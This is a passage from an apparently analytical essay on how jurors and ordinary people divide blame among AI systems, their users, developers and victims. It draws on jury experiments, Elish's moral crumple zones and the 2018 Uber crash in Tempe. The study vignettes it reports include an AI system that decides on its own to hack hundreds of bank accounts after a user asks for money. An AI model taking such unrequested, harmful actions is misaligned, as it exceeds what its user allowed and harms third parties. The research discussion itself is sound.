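| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The first participant gave all 15% to the company. The second divided each of the other three original shares by 0.85, which kept their proportions the same. The third added 15 points to the author's share and 10 to the editor's, and took 10 from the company's, although the facts of the story had not changed.

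Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where the AI system's blame shifts to the victim or the user. If the company should absorb all of the AI system's blame, then blame leaked in the second and third participants' answers, and in 73% of all answers that had blamed the AI system (71 of 97). If the fair baseline is to keep the proportions of blame the same, it leaked only in the third participant's answer, and in 27% of such answers overall (26 of 95).

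The lower figure is better evidence of a bias against victims and users. Most American states that redistribute a bankrupt defendant's share of fault also do so in proportion, so the second participant's answer was not unusual. The higher figure depends on the assumption that a company should answer for everything its system does, as in Diamantis's employee model. Even the lower figure may be inflated, because no comparison group repeated the task with the AI system still on the form, and some participants may just have changed their minds. Those 26 answers were only about 7% of all answers in the analysis.

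The participants' explanations suggest how leakage happens. One gave the AI system 65% of the fault for the deleted records and put no "separate blame" on the company, because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another instead assigned the system's share of the blame to the company because "its creator should bear the burden". California now bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but jurors could still believe that it did.

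### The proposed remedy

Nguyen and colleagues want joint and several liability to apply when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause a single unintended harm. In the third participant's case, this would raise the author's recovery from $30,000 to $75,000. He would still get $15,000 less than under the first participant's answer, because the rule does not reverse a juror's decision to shift fault to the victim. In 23 of the 97 answers, blame shifted only to the victim.

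The rule Nguyen and colleagues propose has precedents in Nevada and Oregon. Both states normally make each careless defendant pay only its own share, but make exceptions for the release of hazardous substances. Nguyen and colleagues accept that their rule could burden smaller AI companies and slow innovation, but think the stronger incentive for safety is worth it.

Jurors who pity a victim may invent a little fault for the company so that it has to pay for everything. The third phase tested this by telling some participants about rules under which a small change in fault can greatly change the payout. Few took advantage of the rules, with only 10 of 258 answers crossing the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 from participants who hadn't been told about it.

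Participants who crossed a threshold and explained why talked about the facts and never mentioned the money. One raised the company's share for the leaked novel from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which it would owe the full damages. This participant based the increase on an assumption that the company had led the editor to think the manuscript would be safe, which the story did not say.

This is encouraging for the proposal but not conclusive. The researchers did not say whether any party was short of money, which removed much of the temptation to let money influence blame. Courts usually keep such evidence from real juries too, but jurors can guess that an AI company is richer than its customer. Best and Donohue's 2012 study of real verdicts, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that juries were less likely to put a victim above 50% fault in states where that would end the claim. The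 study compared different states, so it can't prove that the rule caused the difference.

One possible remedy, which would also protect victims, comes from employment law. In Spencer v. Johnson, a 2021 Pennsylvania case, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% passed the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. A legislature could let jurors give an AI system its own percentage and have the judge add it to the company's. All three participants in the table would then have reached the same result as the first. The drawback is that the company would always bear the system's share, even where jurors blamed the system for following a reckless instruction.

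An online experiment cannot show what real juries would do. All the participants had a degree and experience of online studies, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey did not finish it. They read one paragraph in which the facts were settled and then decided alone. Jurors hear rival accounts from lawyers, often for days, and have to agree with one another, which might correct the leakage or spread it. The same company built and deployed the system in every story, so the results don't show how to divide fault between a developer and a separate deployer.

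### When the AI system chooses the method

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports another set of experiments, which varied how much the AI system decided for itself. British and American participants read versions of a story in which an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts after an exchange with a user. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the result. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without that party.

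| What happened in the story | Blame for user | Blame for AI system | Blame for developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown told the system to hack the bank | 87 | 47 | Not mentioned |
| Brown asked for money quickly; the system chose to hack | 50 | 74 | Not mentioned |
| The system chose both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 | Not mentioned |
| Brown told it to hack; the developer had ignored its own test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
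| Brown asked for money and left it unsupervised; the developer had not tested it properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |

People shifted most of the blame from Brown to the AI system when the system chose the method. Letting it choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. A user who sets a sales target and lets an agent decide how to meet it may therefore avoid most of the blame that people are willing to shift away from him.

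People still blamed the AI system less than a human who did the same thing. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the system told Brown to hack the bank and he did, people rated Brown's blame at 87 and the system's at 57. When the system told him only to make money and he thought of hacking himself, they rated his blame at 94 and the system's at 26.

People still blamed the developer, even though it was furthest from the theft. Mentioning the developer barely changed the ratings for the AI system, but Brown's blame fell from 50 to 36 when he had asked only for money. It fell even though the version that mentioned the developer also said he had gone grocery shopping while the system worked. The comparison is a little shaky because the two groups took part in separate experiments.

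Carro and Lagnado think these results run counter to the responsibility gap, since people still hold humans responsible when the AI system acts on its own. That is true of what people believe in such cases, but Matthias's problem concerns harm that remains after everyone has been careful, and in both stories that mentioned a developer, the developer had done something wrong. The experiments also covered only one kind of crime, and participants only reported what they thought.

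In both studies, many people blamed the AI system itself, separately from the company behind it. Only a quarter of the answers in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment assigned the system any fault, whereas Carro and Lagnado's participants gave it an average of 74 out of 100 when it chose to hack. One likely reason for the difference is that the first group had just learned a legal definition of fault and were judging accidents, while the second were judging a deliberate theft.

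The two studies also measured blame differently. Nguyen and colleagues made participants divide 100% among the parties, so even a juror who thought all three deserved a lot of blame could give more to one only by giving less to another. Carro and Lagnado's participants rated each party separately, and the ratings in the last row of the table add up to about 187. Carro and Lagnado did not ask about the victim, so their results can't confirm leakage in that direction.

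### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a similar tendency before either experiment. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame in the same way, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish uses the term for people who had only limited control over what the system did.

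One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored filters that kept clogging. By contrast, few people blamed the technicians when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public heard about those accidents only months later, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects operators to take most of the blame right after a highly publicized accident.

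Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they do not show how common it is. Nguyen and colleagues describe one driving experiment in which people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. Carro and Lagnado's results partly contradict Elish, since Brown was the nearest human and participants blamed him much less than the developer when he had asked only for money. But these participants learned about the developer's failures at the same time as the theft, which newspaper readers seldom do.

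### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system, so Uber was both developer and deployer. The user was the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. Within days, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the driver.

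The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, took 20 months to reach its conclusions. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, and relied on the driver to act. It had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking. Vasquez, the driver, was looking at her phone and glanced up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

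The board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed three failings by Uber as contributing causes: poor assessment of safety risks, weak supervision of its drivers, and no adequate protection against complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The board found that Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's lax oversight of testing also contributed.

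Visual Expert, a website on human perception and accidents, criticizes the board for pointing to Vasquez in its "probable cause" after agreeing that so much else had gone wrong. But Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, describing the collision as "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber.

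The criminal case followed the police chief's early view. In March 2019, eight months before the board finished, an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was partly responsible for the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid it or make it less severe. But it also called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and Uber had designed a job in which one person had to watch a machine and rarely had to intervene. The better evidence for Elish's idea is that Uber faced no criminal charge for that design, though it settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks.

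People's habits of blame may not explain why the prosecutor did not charge Uber. A company can be charged only if what it did fits a crime in law, and the prosecutor published no detailed reasons. Under Britain's corporate manslaughter law, a prosecutor could have asked a jury to judge how Uber ran its tests.

### Popular blame and just blame

None of this evidence shows who deserves blame, and Carro and Lagnado say they describe people's judgments without endorsing them. Some of those judgments are hard to defend. In one experiment, they described the AI system as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Brown's blame rating was 28, compared with 50 when the story mentioned a single system, though his request was the same. One could fairly object that the law should follow the best theory of fault and correct jurors who depart from it.

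The reply is that juries decide who bears the costs under a rule, whatever the rule was meant to do. Suppose the best theory makes the company 55% at fault for the leaked novel. If the jury decides as the third participant did and the editor has no money, the company pays $30,000 and the author bears $25,000 that the company would have paid under the theory. The company then has less reason to stop its system from memorizing manuscripts. Some losses never reach a jury. Elish warns that people who believe they were at fault may not use their legal rights, so a father who thinks he worded his question badly may never sue over the fever syrup.

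I think the reply is a convincing reason to test rules on ordinary people before adopting them, but not a reason to adopt those people's views. Their errors also don't always favor companies. Valerie Hans, whose research on jurors Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals, though they were also more suspicious of people who sued over injuries.

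Jurors may also blur the distinction between knowledge and carelessness, on which much of the law depends. Carro and Lagnado's participants rated the developer's blame at 78 when it knew of the danger and released the system anyway, and at 82 when it had not tested properly. The comparison is imperfect because the user behaved differently in the two stories. But if jurors think this way, a developer would gain little sympathy by not looking for problems, and jurors would need very clear instructions to apply a law that punishes knowledge much more severely than carelessness.
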